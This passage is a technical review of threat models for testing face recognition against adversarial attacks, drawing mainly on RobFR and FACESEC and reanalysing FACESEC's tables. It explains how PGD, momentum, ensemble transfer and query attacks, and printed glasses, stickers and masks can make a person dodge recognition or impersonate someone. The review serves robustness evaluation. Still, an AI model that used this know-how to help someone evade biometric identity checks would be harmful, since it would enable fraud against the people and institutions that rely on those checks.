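# Threat models for testing face recognition against adversarial attacks: perturbation type, attacker knowledge, goal and capability

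## How a face recognition system decides and how an attacker is described

Face recognition software identifies people, or confirms who they are, from images of their faces. Airports use it at automated border gates, banks to approve payments, and phones in place of a passcode. In 2014, a neural network named DeepFace first rivalled human performance on photographs from the web (Vakhshiteh, Nickabadi and Ramachandra, *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition*, 2020). Deep networks have since become the dominant approach.

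High accuracy on ordinary photographs does not protect these networks against deliberate tampering. A carefully calculated change to an image, often too slight for a person to notice, can make a network match two strangers or fail to match two photographs of the same person. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. The change can also be physical. In one of the first such attacks on a machine learning system, Sharif and colleagues printed eyeglass frames that let the wearer escape recognition or pass as someone else.

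A threat model specifies what a test assumes the attacker wants, knows and can do. Without one, a figure for robustness has no clear meaning. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against directly comparing success rates across threat models, because those rates measure different risks. Two frameworks for testing face recognition set out their threat models in detail. *RobFR* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) tested fifteen networks and two commercial services against small changes to pixels. *FACESEC* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested five networks and added attacks that a person could wear.

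### From photograph to decision

Suppose a traveller stands at a border gate that compares their face with their passport photograph. A first program, the detector, finds the face in the camera's picture and draws a box around it. A second step, alignment, locates landmarks such as the eyes, nose and mouth, then rotates and scales the picture so that they fall in standard positions. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) cites a result in which alignment raised the accuracy of FaceNet, an influential network from 2015, from 98.87% to 99.63%, removing about two thirds of its errors.

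The software then cuts out the face and resizes it. Yang and colleagues used MTCNN, a common detector, to detect and align faces, and produced crops of 112 by 112 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, each crop is 37,632 numbers. A neural network turns these into a much shorter list of numbers, the embedding. Training has pushed embeddings of the same person together and embeddings of different people apart, so the gate can compare two faces by comparing their embeddings.

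Most systems scale every embedding to length one, which leaves two common ways of comparing them. Cosine similarity, c, is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Squared Euclidean distance, d, adds up the squared differences between corresponding entries. For two embeddings a and b of length one,

d = ‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2(a · b) = 2 − 2c.

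The two measures are therefore equivalent, with c = 1 − d/2. Finally, the system compares the result with a threshold. For ArcFace, a widely used face recognition model, Yang and colleagues give a threshold of d = 1.432, below which the system declares the two faces to be the same person. This corresponds to a cosine of 1 − 0.716 = 0.284, or an angle of about 73 degrees. The threshold is a squared distance, which is easy to miss because a footnote in RobFR calls it a "Euclidean threshold". Reading 1.432 as a plain distance would give a cosine threshold of about −0.03, and the system would accept much less similar faces as a match.

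Each network has its own threshold. Across the fifteen networks in RobFR, thresholds range from 1.083 to 1.683, which correspond to cosine similarities of about 0.46 and 0.16. Two photographs with a cosine similarity of 0.3 would count as the same person under ArcFace's threshold but as different people under the strictest one.

A stricter threshold accepts fewer strangers but rejects more rightful users. The false match rate is the share of different-person pairs that the system wrongly accepts. Tong and colleagues fixed this rate at 0.001 for their comparisons of image pairs, so about one pair of strangers in a thousand would pass without any attack. Yang and colleagues instead used the threshold that worked best for each network on the standard pairs of Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a collection of web photographs. That choice favours overall accuracy, but the false match rate can then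 differ between networks. A stricter threshold also makes it easier for an attacker to go unrecognised and harder to pass as somebody else.

The border gate performs verification, which means it compares two images and decides whether they show the same person. Identification means finding which of many enrolled people an image shows, as when the police search a gallery of suspects. Systems also differ in whether their users were in the training data. In a closed-set system, all of them were. For example, an office could train a network on photographs of its hundred employees, with one output per employee. Recognition would then be ordinary classification, with the highest output as the answer. An open-set system compares people who were not in the training data, which is the only practical arrangement for a border. It has to rely on distances between embeddings, and for identification it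 picks the gallery image whose embedding is closest to that of the new image.

Tong and colleagues tested identification in their closed-set systems and verification in their open-set ones, so the two settings they compare differ in task as well as training data.

### How large a change is

Tests against small changes usually measure the size of a change with a norm, which reduces the whole difference between two images to a single number. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 and the limit is 8, the attacker may change every value in the image, but none by more than 8. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of all squared changes, so a limit on it restricts the overall change but lets the attacker distribute it unevenly. Because the networks in RobFR take images of different sizes, Yang and colleagues divide the L2 norm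 by the square root of the number of values, which gives a kind of average change per value (the root mean square).

The two norms can rank the same pair of changes in opposite orders. In a 112 by 112 colour crop, raising a single value from 0 to 255 gives an L-infinity norm of 255, the largest possible, but an averaged L2 norm of only about 1.3. Shifting every value by 8 gives 8 for both norms. The limit a test sets on the norm is the perturbation budget, usually written ε.

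In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that such norm limits match real threats poorly. They still defend using them because the definition is exact enough for anyone to check a claim against it, and because a system that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks. However, a system that passes the bounded test can still be fooled by an attacker wearing printed glasses.

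Recorded fraud uses even cruder methods, which a perturbation norm does not measure. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, cites the identity service ID.me, which counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures and videos of others. One man later got through with wigs and fake driver's licences.

### Computing an attack image

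The simplest case to follow is a white-box attack, in which the attacker has full access to the network. Suppose this attacker wants to dodge, that is, to stop the system from matching them to their own identity. They hold a photograph x of themselves, and the system holds a reference photograph r. Let D be the squared distance between the two embeddings. The attacker wants to raise D above the threshold without exceeding the budget. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), works like this under an L-infinity limit:

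1. Run the current image through the network and compute D.
2. Compute the gradient of D with respect to the image. It holds one number for each pixel value, which gives the rate at which D would grow if that value rose slightly. The calculation is the one that engineers use to train networks, except that the image changes and the network stays fixed.
3. Keep only the sign of each number, and move every pixel value by a small step α in that direction.
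4. Check every value against the original photograph. Wherever one has moved by more than ε, set it back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Start again from the new image, and repeat for a fixed number of rounds.

In symbols, one round is

xₜ₊₁ = clip( xₜ + α · sign(∇D(xₜ, r)) ),

where ∇D is the gradient and "clip" stands for step 4. In an impersonation attack, which aims to make a face match a chosen other person, r is a photograph of the victim and the step has a minus sign, so that D shrinks until it falls below the threshold. For a closed-set classifier the attacker replaces D with the classification error.

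The projection is needed because the steps can add up to more than the budget. Yang and colleagues set the step size to 1.5ε divided by the number of rounds. With a budget ε of 8 and 100 rounds, each step is 0.12, so a value that always moved in the same direction would change by 12 levels, 4 more than allowed. They ran this procedure as the basic iterative method, having found that PGD performed about equally well. The fast gradient sign method, an older attack that needs less computation, takes a single step of size ε. It tends to do worse because the gradient is accurate only close to the point where the attacker computed it.

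The same procedure can simulate glasses. Tong and colleagues multiply the change by a mask, a grid with ones where the attacker may alter the image and zeros elsewhere. For faint noise, the mask covers the whole image and the budget is 8 out of 255. For glasses, it covers only the frame and the budget is the full 255, so the attacker can print any colour there.

### Attacking a system from outside

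PGD requires the model's gradient, but a bank does not release its network. Black-box attacks work without access to the target model, and there are two main types.

In a transfer attack, the attacker runs PGD on a surrogate, a model they own, and submits the resulting image to the target. This often works because networks trained for the same task tend to share weaknesses. It also often fails, because an image computed against one network may not mislead another. An attacker can improve the odds in two ways.

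The first is momentum. Instead of following the latest gradient alone, the attacker keeps a running total g of past gradients, each scaled to the same size, and steps in the direction of that total:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇D / ‖∇D‖₁.

The factor μ sets how quickly old gradients fade. Yang and colleagues use μ = 1, so every round counts equally. Directions that recur from round to round add up, while erratic ones, which may reflect quirks of the surrogate, tend to cancel. Momentum therefore helps attacks transfer to other networks. It did slightly worse in RobFR when the attacker had access to the target network's internals. To dodge ArcFace, the median image needed a change of 1.62 pixel levels with momentum and 1.53 without.

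The second is to attack an ensemble of several surrogates at once. When the target's architecture is secret, Tong and colleagues combine the outputs of four networks with other architectures and compute one image against the combination. An image that misleads all four is more likely to mislead a fifth, but the attacker must obtain or train all four.

A query attack learns from the target's own answers instead of using a surrogate. If the system returns a similarity score, the attacker can make many small changes to the image and estimate the gradient from how the score changes. If it returns only a yes or no, the attacker can start with an image that already gets the desired answer and search along the boundary between yes and no for one closer to the original photograph. According to NIST, recent query methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. That is a small number for a web service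 that charges by the call, but a large one for a phone that locks after a few failures. Tong and colleagues left out query attacks because they need many online probes. Query and surrogate attacks can overlap, since an attacker can also use the target's answers to train a surrogate.

Carlini and colleagues think the white-box test, in which the attacker knows the system's design, should come first. They invoke Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. Robustness against an attacker with full knowledge implies robustness against one with less, and a defence that depends on the attacker's ignorance fails once the design leaks. Yang and colleagues also run black-box tests, in which the attacker lacks this knowledge, because anyone who attacks a commercial service is in that position. The white-box test measures the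 worst case. An operator who wants to know the present danger from outsiders needs the black-box result, which is valid only while the design stays secret.

### Counting successes

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal. Yang and colleagues compute it over pairs of images. They attack one image in each pair, have the system classify the pair as a match or non-match, and count the wrong answers. They use pairs showing the same person for dodging and pairs showing two different people for impersonation. Tong and colleagues define the rate as one minus the system's accuracy on attacked images.

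Both definitions can count mistakes that the system would have made anyway as successes for the attacker. The effect is tiny for an ArcFace model with 99.5% accuracy on clean pairs. It is larger for models that have undergone adversarial training, in which they train on attacked images to build up resistance. One such model in RobFR has a clean accuracy of 91.3%, so an attacker who did nothing would have a success rate of almost 9%, averaged over matching and non-matching pairs. Many researchers avoid the problem by counting only images that the system got right before the attack, but Carlini and colleagues note that practice varies.

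Testers can also fix the goal and search for the smallest budget that achieves it. Yang and colleagues do this for each pair and report the median budget. Unlike a higher success rate, a higher median means a stronger system.

### Four questions about the attacker

Tong and colleagues describe an attacker by the type of perturbation they use, their knowledge, their goal and their capability. The attacker might be, for example, a gambler whose photograph is on a casino's watchlist.

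- **Perturbation type.** The gambler cannot edit the casino's video, so faint noise over the whole image is out of reach. Printed glasses are not.
- **Knowledge.** They may have heard that the casino runs an ArcFace network without knowing which photographs went into its training.
- **Goal.** They want to dodge. A thief who hoped to draw on a wealthy member's credit would want to impersonate.
- **Capability.** With time and money, the gambler can have a pattern computed for their own face. A seller who supplies one design to twenty customers needs a universal perturbation, a single change that works on many faces.

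This way of describing attackers is older than deep learning. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, traces research on attacks against machine learning to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes could get spam past a filter while leaving the message readable. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), Barreno, Nelson and colleagues sorted attacks along three axes: whether the attacker tampers with the training data or only probes the finished system, whether they want to get something past the system or make it useless, and whether they care about one particular input or any input. Their fuller version, *The security of machine learning* (2010), defined a threat model as a profile of the attacker's motivation and capabilities, and counted knowledge among the capabilities.

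Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017) made the attacker's knowledge a separate category in the framework they set out in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, which first appeared in a journal in 2014. They ask separately whether the attacker knows the training data, the features, the learning algorithm, the trained parameters, and the system's answers. They define capability as control over data, meaning how many samples the attacker can alter, which features, and by how much. Biometric authentication was one of their three test cases, and *Adversarial biometric recognition*, by Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, applied the approach to face recognition.

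Carlini and colleagues kept the three headings of goals, knowledge and capabilities, and argued from scientific method that an experiment must be able to refute a claim of robustness. Unless the claim specifies which attacks count, either no experiment can refute it or a trivial one can, such as replacing the photograph altogether. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a test of image classifiers that shares four authors with RobFR, uses the same three headings, and RobFR adopted them for face recognition.

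FACESEC's fourth dimension, perturbation type, therefore comes largely from splitting an earlier one. Biggio and colleagues would have counted the choice between noise and glasses as part of capability, because it determines which features the attacker can change. FACESEC lists that choice separately and uses "capability" only for whether the attacker can compute a new change for every face.

The current edition of NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, March 2025), is meant to give the whole field a standard vocabulary. It classifies attacks by the stage of learning at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Sources still use "capability" in different ways, and they disagree about which category the ability to query a system belongs to.

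| Source | What "capability" covers | Where queries belong |
|---|---|---|
| Barreno and colleagues (2010) | Knowledge of the algorithm and training data; control over data | Capability |
| Biggio and colleagues | Control over training and test data | Knowledge |
| Carlini and colleagues | Limits on the change to the input | Knowledge |
| Yang and colleagues | The perturbation budget in L2 or L-infinity | No query attacks in the scheme |
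| Tong and colleagues | A change for each image, or one for many | Knowledge |
| NIST | Six powers, among them control of test data and query access | Capability |

Vakhshiteh and colleagues come closest to reversing the terms: their "adversarial capacity" is the amount the attacker knows about the model.

Other terms also differ in meaning between sources. A "targeted" attack focuses on one particular input in Barreno's scheme, but in FACESEC it aims for one particular wrong identity, so it means impersonation. "Evasion" is often a synonym for dodging, but NIST's taxonomy uses it for any change to an input that misleads a trained model, including impersonation. NIST uses "gray-box", between white-box and black-box, for an attacker who knows a network's architecture but not its parameters.

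Such differences can lead to two different descriptions of the same attacker. Suppose an attacker computes separate noise for each photograph and keeps it within 8 levels out of 255. This attacker's capability is small by RobFR's definition, because the budget is small, but it is the higher of FACESEC's two levels, because the attacker can compute a new perturbation for every face.

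## FACESEC: what an attacker gains from knowing the training data or the architecture

FACESEC treats the description of an attacker as an input to the test. Tong and colleagues write the whole procedure as

Robustness = Evaluate(S, ⟨P, K, G, C⟩),

where S is the system under test and the angle brackets hold the attacker: perturbation type P, knowledge K, goal G and capability C. In this scheme a system has one robustness figure for each attacker, not a single figure overall. By changing one letter and keeping the other three, a tester can measure how much that part of the description matters.

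Tong and colleagues write a face recognition system as S = f(h; D), where f is the training procedure, h is the architecture (the layout of the network before training), and D is the set of photographs used to train it. An attacker knows both h and D in an ordinary white-box test and neither in an ordinary black-box test, so these tests can't show which is worth more. They tested the attacker's knowledge of each separately and concluded that accurate knowledge of the architecture is "significantly more important" than knowledge of the training data. Their tables show a large gap, but it is harder to say how much of it comes from the architecture itself, because other things changed along with it.

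### Five systems in two versions

The five target systems are public models that anyone can download.

| System | Architecture | Loss function | Training photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace | Its own, also named VGGFace | Triplet | Its own collection, also named VGGFace |
| FaceNet | InceptionResNet | Triplet | CASIA-WebFace |
| ArcFace18 | IResNet18 | ArcFace | MS-Celeb-1M |
| ArcFace50 | IResNet50 | ArcFace | MS-Celeb-1M |
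| ArcFace101 | IResNet101 | ArcFace | MS-Celeb-1M |

The three ArcFace systems were trained on the same photographs with the same loss function and differ only in depth. VGGFace and FaceNet differ from the ArcFace systems and from each other in both architecture and training data.

For the open-set tests, Tong and colleagues used the models as downloaded. Each model had to match 100 frontal photographs from LFW, one per person, with a second photograph of the same person.

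The closed-set tests required a classifier trained on the people it had to identify. Tong and colleagues picked 100 people from VGGFace2, another public collection, and used 150 photographs of each person for training, 30 for validation and one for the test. They built each classifier by adding a final layer with 100 outputs, one per person, to a copy of the corresponding downloaded model. They then trained the classifier for 60 passes through the 15,000 training photographs.

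### What the attacker computes

The attacker's goal and the type of system together determine which quantity the attacker tries to raise or lower. There are four combinations:

- **Closed-set dodging:** maximise ℓ(S(x + Mδ), y)
- **Closed-set impersonation:** minimise ℓ(S(x + Mδ), yₜ)
- **Open-set dodging:** maximise d(S(x + Mδ), S(x\*))
- **Open-set impersonation:** minimise d(S(x + Mδ), S(xₜ\*))

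In every case the change δ must stay within the budget, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. The attacker's photograph is x, and the mask M confines the change to an area such as a pair of glasses. In the closed-set formulas, y is the attacker's identity and yₜ is the victim's. In the open-set formulas, x\* and xₜ\* are the stored photographs of the attacker and the victim.

The function ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to a particular person. If the classifier gives the right person a probability of 0.98, ℓ is about 0.02, and if an attack pushes that probability down to 0.10, ℓ rises to 2.3. The function d is one minus the cosine similarity of two face embeddings, so it grows as the embeddings become less similar.

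An attacker who dodges a closed-set classifier is identified as someone else, because the classifier assigns every face to one of its 100 people. In an open-set system, dodging means the attacker's face fails to match their own stored photograph.

### Four levels of knowledge

An attacker without full knowledge of the system needs a surrogate model, and what they know determines which one they can build. The levels of knowledge in the closed-set tests are as follows.

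| The attacker knows | Architecture of the surrogate | Photographs used to train it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (K = ∅) | The other four, combined | Other photographs of the same 100 people |
| The training set (K = {D}) | The other four, combined | The target's own |
| The architecture (K = {h}) | The target's own | Other photographs of the same 100 people |
| Both (K = {D, h}) | No surrogate needed: the attack runs on the target | – |

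The combined surrogate is an ensemble, and all the surrogate attacks use momentum as well.

An attacker who knows "nothing" in this scheme still knows which 100 people the system recognises and has photographs of them from the same collection. *Wild Patterns* had already warned that so-called zero-knowledge attackers know at least what a system is for, and therefore roughly what kind of data it was trained on. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a review of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, grades attackers by whether their data overlap with the target's not at all, partly or completely. Having the same kind of photographs of the same people would count as complete overlap, the most favourable grade for an attacker. The review mentions face recognition as a case where an attacker might have only a few suitable photographs, and it cites work in which attacks became much less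 successful without a high overlap.

The step from "nothing" to "training set" therefore measures only what an attacker gains from having the exact training photographs instead of other photographs of the same people. An attacker who did not know who was enrolled might gain far more from a leaked training set.

### The closed-set results for dodging

The table gives the percentage of test photographs on which the attacker dodged recognition. "Noise" is a faint change over the whole image, computed with PGD. The other three attacks simulate things a person could wear: printed glasses, stickers on the cheeks and forehead, and a face mask with a coloured grid.

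| Target | Attack | Nothing known | Training set known | Architecture known | Both known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace | Noise | 40 | 51 | 93 | 94 |
| | Glasses | 23 | 28 | 70 | 99 |
| | Stickers | 5 | 6 | 47 | 98 |
| | Mask | 26 | 32 | 63 | 100 |
| FaceNet | Noise | 83 | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| | Glasses | 13 | 16 | 90 | 100 |
| | Stickers | 1 | 1 | 92 | 100 |
| | Mask | 30 | 42 | 83 | 100 |
| ArcFace18 | Noise | 87 | 92 | 97 | 100 |
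| | Glasses | 6 | 6 | 44 | 100 |
| | Stickers | 1 | 1 | 37 | 100 |
| | Mask | 27 | 33 | 71 | 100 |
| ArcFace50 | Noise | 87 | 90 | 81 | 99 |
| | Glasses | 9 | 12 | 44 | 99 |
| | Stickers | 0 | 1 | 14 | 94 |
| | Mask | 29 | 36 | 67 | 99 |
| ArcFace101 | Noise | 81 | 78 | 86 | 96 |
| | Glasses | 3 | 3 | 26 | 98 |
| | Stickers | 4 | 4 | 8 | 95 |
| | Mask | 26 | 36 | 54 | 99 |

The contrast is most striking for stickers on FaceNet, which worked 1% of the time for an attacker who knew only the training set and 92% of the time for one who knew only the architecture. Averaged over all twenty rows, attacks succeeded 29% of the time when the attacker knew neither, 33% with the training set, 63% with the architecture and 98.5% with both. Knowing the training set alone thus added about 4 percentage points, and knowing the architecture alone added about 34.

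Some rows do not fit the pattern. Noise against ArcFace50 succeeded 87% of the time when the attacker knew nothing and only 81% when they knew the architecture. Against ArcFace101, noise succeeded slightly less often when the attacker knew the training set (78%) than when they knew nothing (81%). The success rate of stickers against ArcFace101 rose only from 4% to 8% when the attacker learned the architecture.

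### Sampling error

Every rate in the table comes from 100 photographs, so each photograph is worth one percentage point. If the true success rate is p, the standard error of the measured rate is

√( p(1 − p) / 100 ).

The standard error is largest at p = 0.5, where it is 5 points and the 95% margin is about 10 points either way. The squared standard error of a difference between two rates is the sum of their squared standard errors.

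The 6-point drop for ArcFace50, from 87% to 81%, has a standard error of about 5.2 points. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. A paired comparison might be more precise because both rates come from the same photographs, but the table gives only totals, not which photographs fooled the system in each case. The 91-point gap for stickers on FaceNet has a standard error of about 3 points, so sampling error cannot explain it.

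The same calculation for the other rows supports part of the published conclusion. Knowing the architecture helped the attacker more than knowing the training set in 19 of the 20 rows, and in 16 of them the lead exceeds the 95% margin. The other four rows are noise against the three ArcFace systems and stickers against ArcFace101. None of the 20 gains from learning the training set exceeds its margin, but 13 are positive, six are zero and one is negative, so the exact photographs probably help a little. The gain is most consistent for masks, where all five rates rose, by 6 to 12 points.

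These margins account only for the choice of test photographs. Retraining a surrogate from another random start could also change the results, but a single figure for each combination is not enough to tell by how much.

### Shared starting weights

In the closed-set tests, an attacker who knew the target's architecture probably also had the weights from which the target's training started. Tong and colleagues describe only one way of making a closed-set model, which is to take the downloaded model with the chosen architecture and continue training it. If they made the surrogates this way too, a surrogate with the target's architecture started from the same weights as the target and differed from it only in the last stage of training, which used a different set of photographs of the same people. A surrogate with another architecture started from a different downloaded model.

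FACESEC does not fully separate knowledge of the training data from knowledge of the architecture. The training set D contains only the 15,000 photographs used in the last stage of training. *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2018) reports that the public VGGFace model had already been trained on 2.6 million. An attacker who knows the training set therefore has less than 1% of the photographs that shaped the target, while one who knows the architecture starts with a network already trained on the rest.

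Wang and colleagues showed that an attacker can fool a classifier by using the public model it was built from, without access to the classifier itself. They turned the same VGGFace model into a classifier for 65 other people. The attack altered a photograph until the public model's internal values for it resembled those for a photograph of the victim. If the classifier's early layers are copied from the public model, the classifier should then confuse the two people as well. When the operator had frozen all the copied layers and trained only the new final one, the classifier identified the altered photograph as the chosen victim in 92.6% of attempts. The dodging version of the attack always worked.

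The attack succeeded far less often when the operator retrained every layer. Wang and colleagues tested this on a flower classifier, where the attack produced the chosen wrong answer only 1.1% of the time and any wrong answer 37% of the time.

Tong and colleagues do not say whether the copied layers were frozen during the 60 passes of training, but their results suggest that these layers changed. If the layers had been frozen, the surrogate and the target would have been identical up to the final layer, and an attack on one should usually have worked on the other. But stickers computed on a surrogate with ArcFace101's architecture fooled ArcFace101 only 8% of the time, compared with 95% for stickers computed on ArcFace101 itself.

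Retraining makes attacks transfer less well between two such networks, but doesn't necessarily stop them from transferring. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2020) examines a similar situation to FACESEC's, in which the surrogate and target both start from a third network and then train on different data. In one test, the surrogate and target were trained to classify different collections of handwritten digits. The target still classified more than 80% of the attacked digits correctly when the two networks had trained independently, about 71% when both had started from the same parent network, and only 18% when the target had started from the surrogate itself.

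In another test by Zhang and colleagues, sharing a parent network made the attacks transfer less well by their measure. They suspect that the parent's training data were too different from the two later tasks. That explanation would not apply to FACESEC, because its parent networks had already learned to recognise faces.

Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, compared the value of public weights with that of other knowledge. One attacker used only the public network from which the target had started. Another used a near-copy of the target, which had started from the same network and been retrained in the same way except for the batch size (the number of images processed at a time). On average, the first attacker did as well or better. In a wider comparison of 352 image classifiers, they also found that attacks through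 retrained surrogates were much weaker when the operator had retrained all the target's weights.

These experiments used images of digits and everyday objects, so they show that shared weights can help an attacker but not how much they helped in FACESEC. To measure that, Tong and colleagues would have needed to add a surrogate with the target's architecture but unrelated starting weights. FACESEC's K does not include the trained parameters, which *Wild Patterns* treats as a separate item of knowledge. K = {h} therefore describes both an attacker who knows only the architecture and one who also has the right pretrained weights.

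Until someone runs that test, the safest reading of the closed-set table is that it measures the value of knowing which public model the operator started from. This matters in practice because outsiders can sometimes identify that model. For each of several public models, Wang and colleagues designed a fingerprint image that drives the last copied layer's output to zero. If the operator built on that model and froze its layers, the classifier then gives nearly equal scores to all its classes. This method identified the right public model for all seven classifiers they tried, and it could distinguish two releases of one architecture that differed only in their weights.

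### The open-set check

The open-set tests come closer to isolating the effect of the architecture. For these tests, Tong and colleagues trained a sixth model, FaceNet+, which has FaceNet's architecture but was trained on photographs from VGGFace2 instead of CASIA-WebFace. Noise computed on FaceNet+ dodged FaceNet in 94% of tests. Among the three ArcFace models, which were trained on the same photographs but differ in depth, noise computed on one model dodged another only about 50% of the time.

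This comparison avoids the closed-set problem as long as FaceNet+ was trained from scratch, which the description implies but does not state. With 100 photographs for each rate, the 44-point gap is about eight times its standard error. A difference in depth is fairly mild, so if it makes half of the attacks fail, matching the architecture precisely seems to matter.

However, the two rates describe attacks on different targets. If FaceNet is easier to dodge than the ArcFace models, it will produce a higher rate whichever surrogate the attacker uses. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) provides some evidence that FaceNet is easier to dodge. It tested a printed patch, tuned on an ArcFace model, on ten people in front of a camera. ArcFace misidentified the wearers in 63% to 72% of video frames, depending on the lighting and the database, and FaceNet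 in 92% to 99%, although the attackers had not used FaceNet to design the patch.

A fairer test would keep one target and change the surrogate. For example, an attacker could target FaceNet using one surrogate with the same architecture but different training data, and another with the same training data but a different architecture. This test isn't possible with the six models, because no other model was trained on CASIA-WebFace. It isn't possible for the ArcFace models either, because none of their architectures appears with a second training set.

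The advantage of a matching architecture also depended on the type of attack. Tong and colleagues report that in the open-set tests, stickers transferred poorly and masks transferred well, whether the two models shared an architecture or training data. The open-set evidence for their claim therefore comes mainly from noise attacks.

They draw a second conclusion from the attacks with nothing known, which is that open-set systems are more vulnerable than closed-set ones. They give these open-set results for two targets:

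| Target | System | Noise | Glasses | Stickers | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace | Closed-set | 40 | 23 | 5 | 26 |
| | Open-set | 26 | 79 | 56 | 67 |
| FaceNet | Closed-set | 83 | 13 | 1 | 30 |
| | Open-set | 55 | 54 | 13 | 62 |

All six rates for wearable attacks are higher in the open-set systems, but both rates for faint noise are lower, so the conclusion holds only for wearable attacks. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of having enrolled users in the training data, because the two settings differ in task, test photographs and surrogates.

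### Four surrogates against one

The number of surrogates also complicates the closed-set comparison. An attacker who does not know the architecture gets four, while one who knows it gets only one. Because ensembles help attacks transfer, this favours the attacker who knows less about the architecture.

Tong and colleagues measured this advantage. They gave the attacker the target's training photographs but not its architecture, and tried one surrogate and four, each with and without momentum. For the single surrogate, they report only the best of four candidates. The table shows the success rates of noise attacks, in percent. The last column repeats the earlier results for a single surrogate with the target's architecture but different training photographs.

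| Target | One other architecture | One, with momentum | Four others | Four, with momentum | The target's architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace | 8 | 16 | 43 | 51 | 93 |
| FaceNet | 42 | 52 | 73 | 83 | 100 |
| ArcFace18 | 42 | 51 | 87 | 92 | 97 |
| ArcFace50 | 35 | 55 | 86 | 90 | 81 |
| ArcFace101 | 32 | 39 | 71 | 78 | 86 |

A fair comparison gives each attacker one surrogate and uses momentum for both. The average success rate is then 43% for an attacker who has the exact training photographs but uses another architecture, and 91% for one who uses the target's architecture. This lead of 49 points shrinks to 13 when the attacker without the target's architecture uses four surrogates, so the ensemble comparison understates how much knowing the architecture helps in noise attacks.

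It also explains the odd result for ArcFace50. One surrogate with the right architecture (81%) does much better than one with another architecture (55%), but worse than four of the others together (90%). An attacker who knows the architecture could also use the other four, or ignore that knowledge altogether, so the drop from 87% to 81% reflects the method that Tong and colleagues assigned to each level of knowledge, not a disadvantage of knowing more.

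When the target is an ArcFace model, some of the four "other" architectures are closely related to it. For ArcFace50, the ensemble includes ArcFace18 and ArcFace101, which started from models with the same loss function and the same original training data. This may partly explain why noise succeeds so often against ArcFace targets when the attacker supposedly knows nothing. It cannot be the whole explanation, because noise still succeeded 83% of the time against FaceNet, whose ensemble contains no closely related model.

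The number of surrogates made less difference for wearable attacks. Compared with one surrogate and no momentum, four surrogates with momentum raised success by at most 11 points for glasses and 4 for stickers. Tong and colleagues write that the ensemble contributed more than momentum in most cases. That is true for noise, but for masks momentum alone raised success by an average of 10 points and the ensemble alone by 7. The number of surrogates therefore has little to do with the large advantage of a matching architecture for glasses, stickers and masks. The shared starting weights could still explain that advantage.

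### How much a black-box score depends on the surrogate

Tong and colleagues describe the result for an attacker who knows neither the training data nor the architecture as an upper bound on robustness. This is literally correct. If such an attacker's noise dodges VGGFace on 40 of 100 photographs, VGGFace can be at most 60% robust against this kind of attacker on those photographs. But the bound depends on which attack the tester ran, and a better surrogate model would lower it.

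The results for VGGFace show how far the bound can move even when the target and the attacker's knowledge of it stay the same. With one surrogate and no momentum, the attack succeeded 8% of the time, which would put the bound at 92%. With four surrogates and momentum, it succeeded 51% of the time, and the bound fell to 49%. Tong and colleagues ran this experiment with the training set known and did not repeat it for an attacker who knows nothing about the target. But the zero-knowledge attacks use the same kind of ensemble and the same momentum, so their success very likely depends on these choices in a similar way.

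Even the 8% figure overstates how well a typical attacker with one surrogate would do. It comes from the best of four surrogates, which Tong and colleagues identified by trying all four on the target. An outsider who cannot test images on the system would have to guess which surrogate to use.

FACESEC stops noise attacks after 40 rounds and wearable attacks after 200. Suya and colleagues argue that real attackers care about how much time they have, not how many rounds they run. When the researchers gave transfer attacks equal time instead of equal rounds, some could run for more rounds and succeeded more often.

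More recent work on image classifiers supports the point about surrogates. Many papers compare transfer attacks by computing noise on an ordinary ResNet-50 with a budget of 16 out of 255, twice FACESEC's. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that attacks using a different surrogate can be highly successful under the same rules, and concludes that this common test can overestimate how well attacks transfer.

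An outsider may have little to guide that choice. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) attacked commercial vision services from Alibaba, Baidu, Amazon and Google on two tasks, recognising objects and classifying faces by gender. For each task they used 36,000 altered images, computed under 180 combinations of settings. None of the three surrogate architectures they compared was consistently the best, and success did not rise or fall steadily with the surrogate's depth. These results do not contradict FACESEC, since Mao and colleagues did not know which architectures the services used and could not match them on purpose. A matching architecture may help an attacker greatly, but only if the attacker can find out which architecture the target uses.

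## FACESEC: kinds of perturbation, shared perturbations and a defended model

When the attacker knew everything about a closed-set system and only wanted to dodge, every kind of perturbation in FACESEC succeeded more than 90% of the time, so that test can't show which kind is the most dangerous. Tong and colleagues made the attacker's task harder in two further experiments, one where several people had to share a single perturbation and one where the target had been through training meant to make it resist such attacks. Face masks were the most effective perturbation in most of these tests, though the size of their advantage depends partly on how the attack works.

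### The four perturbations

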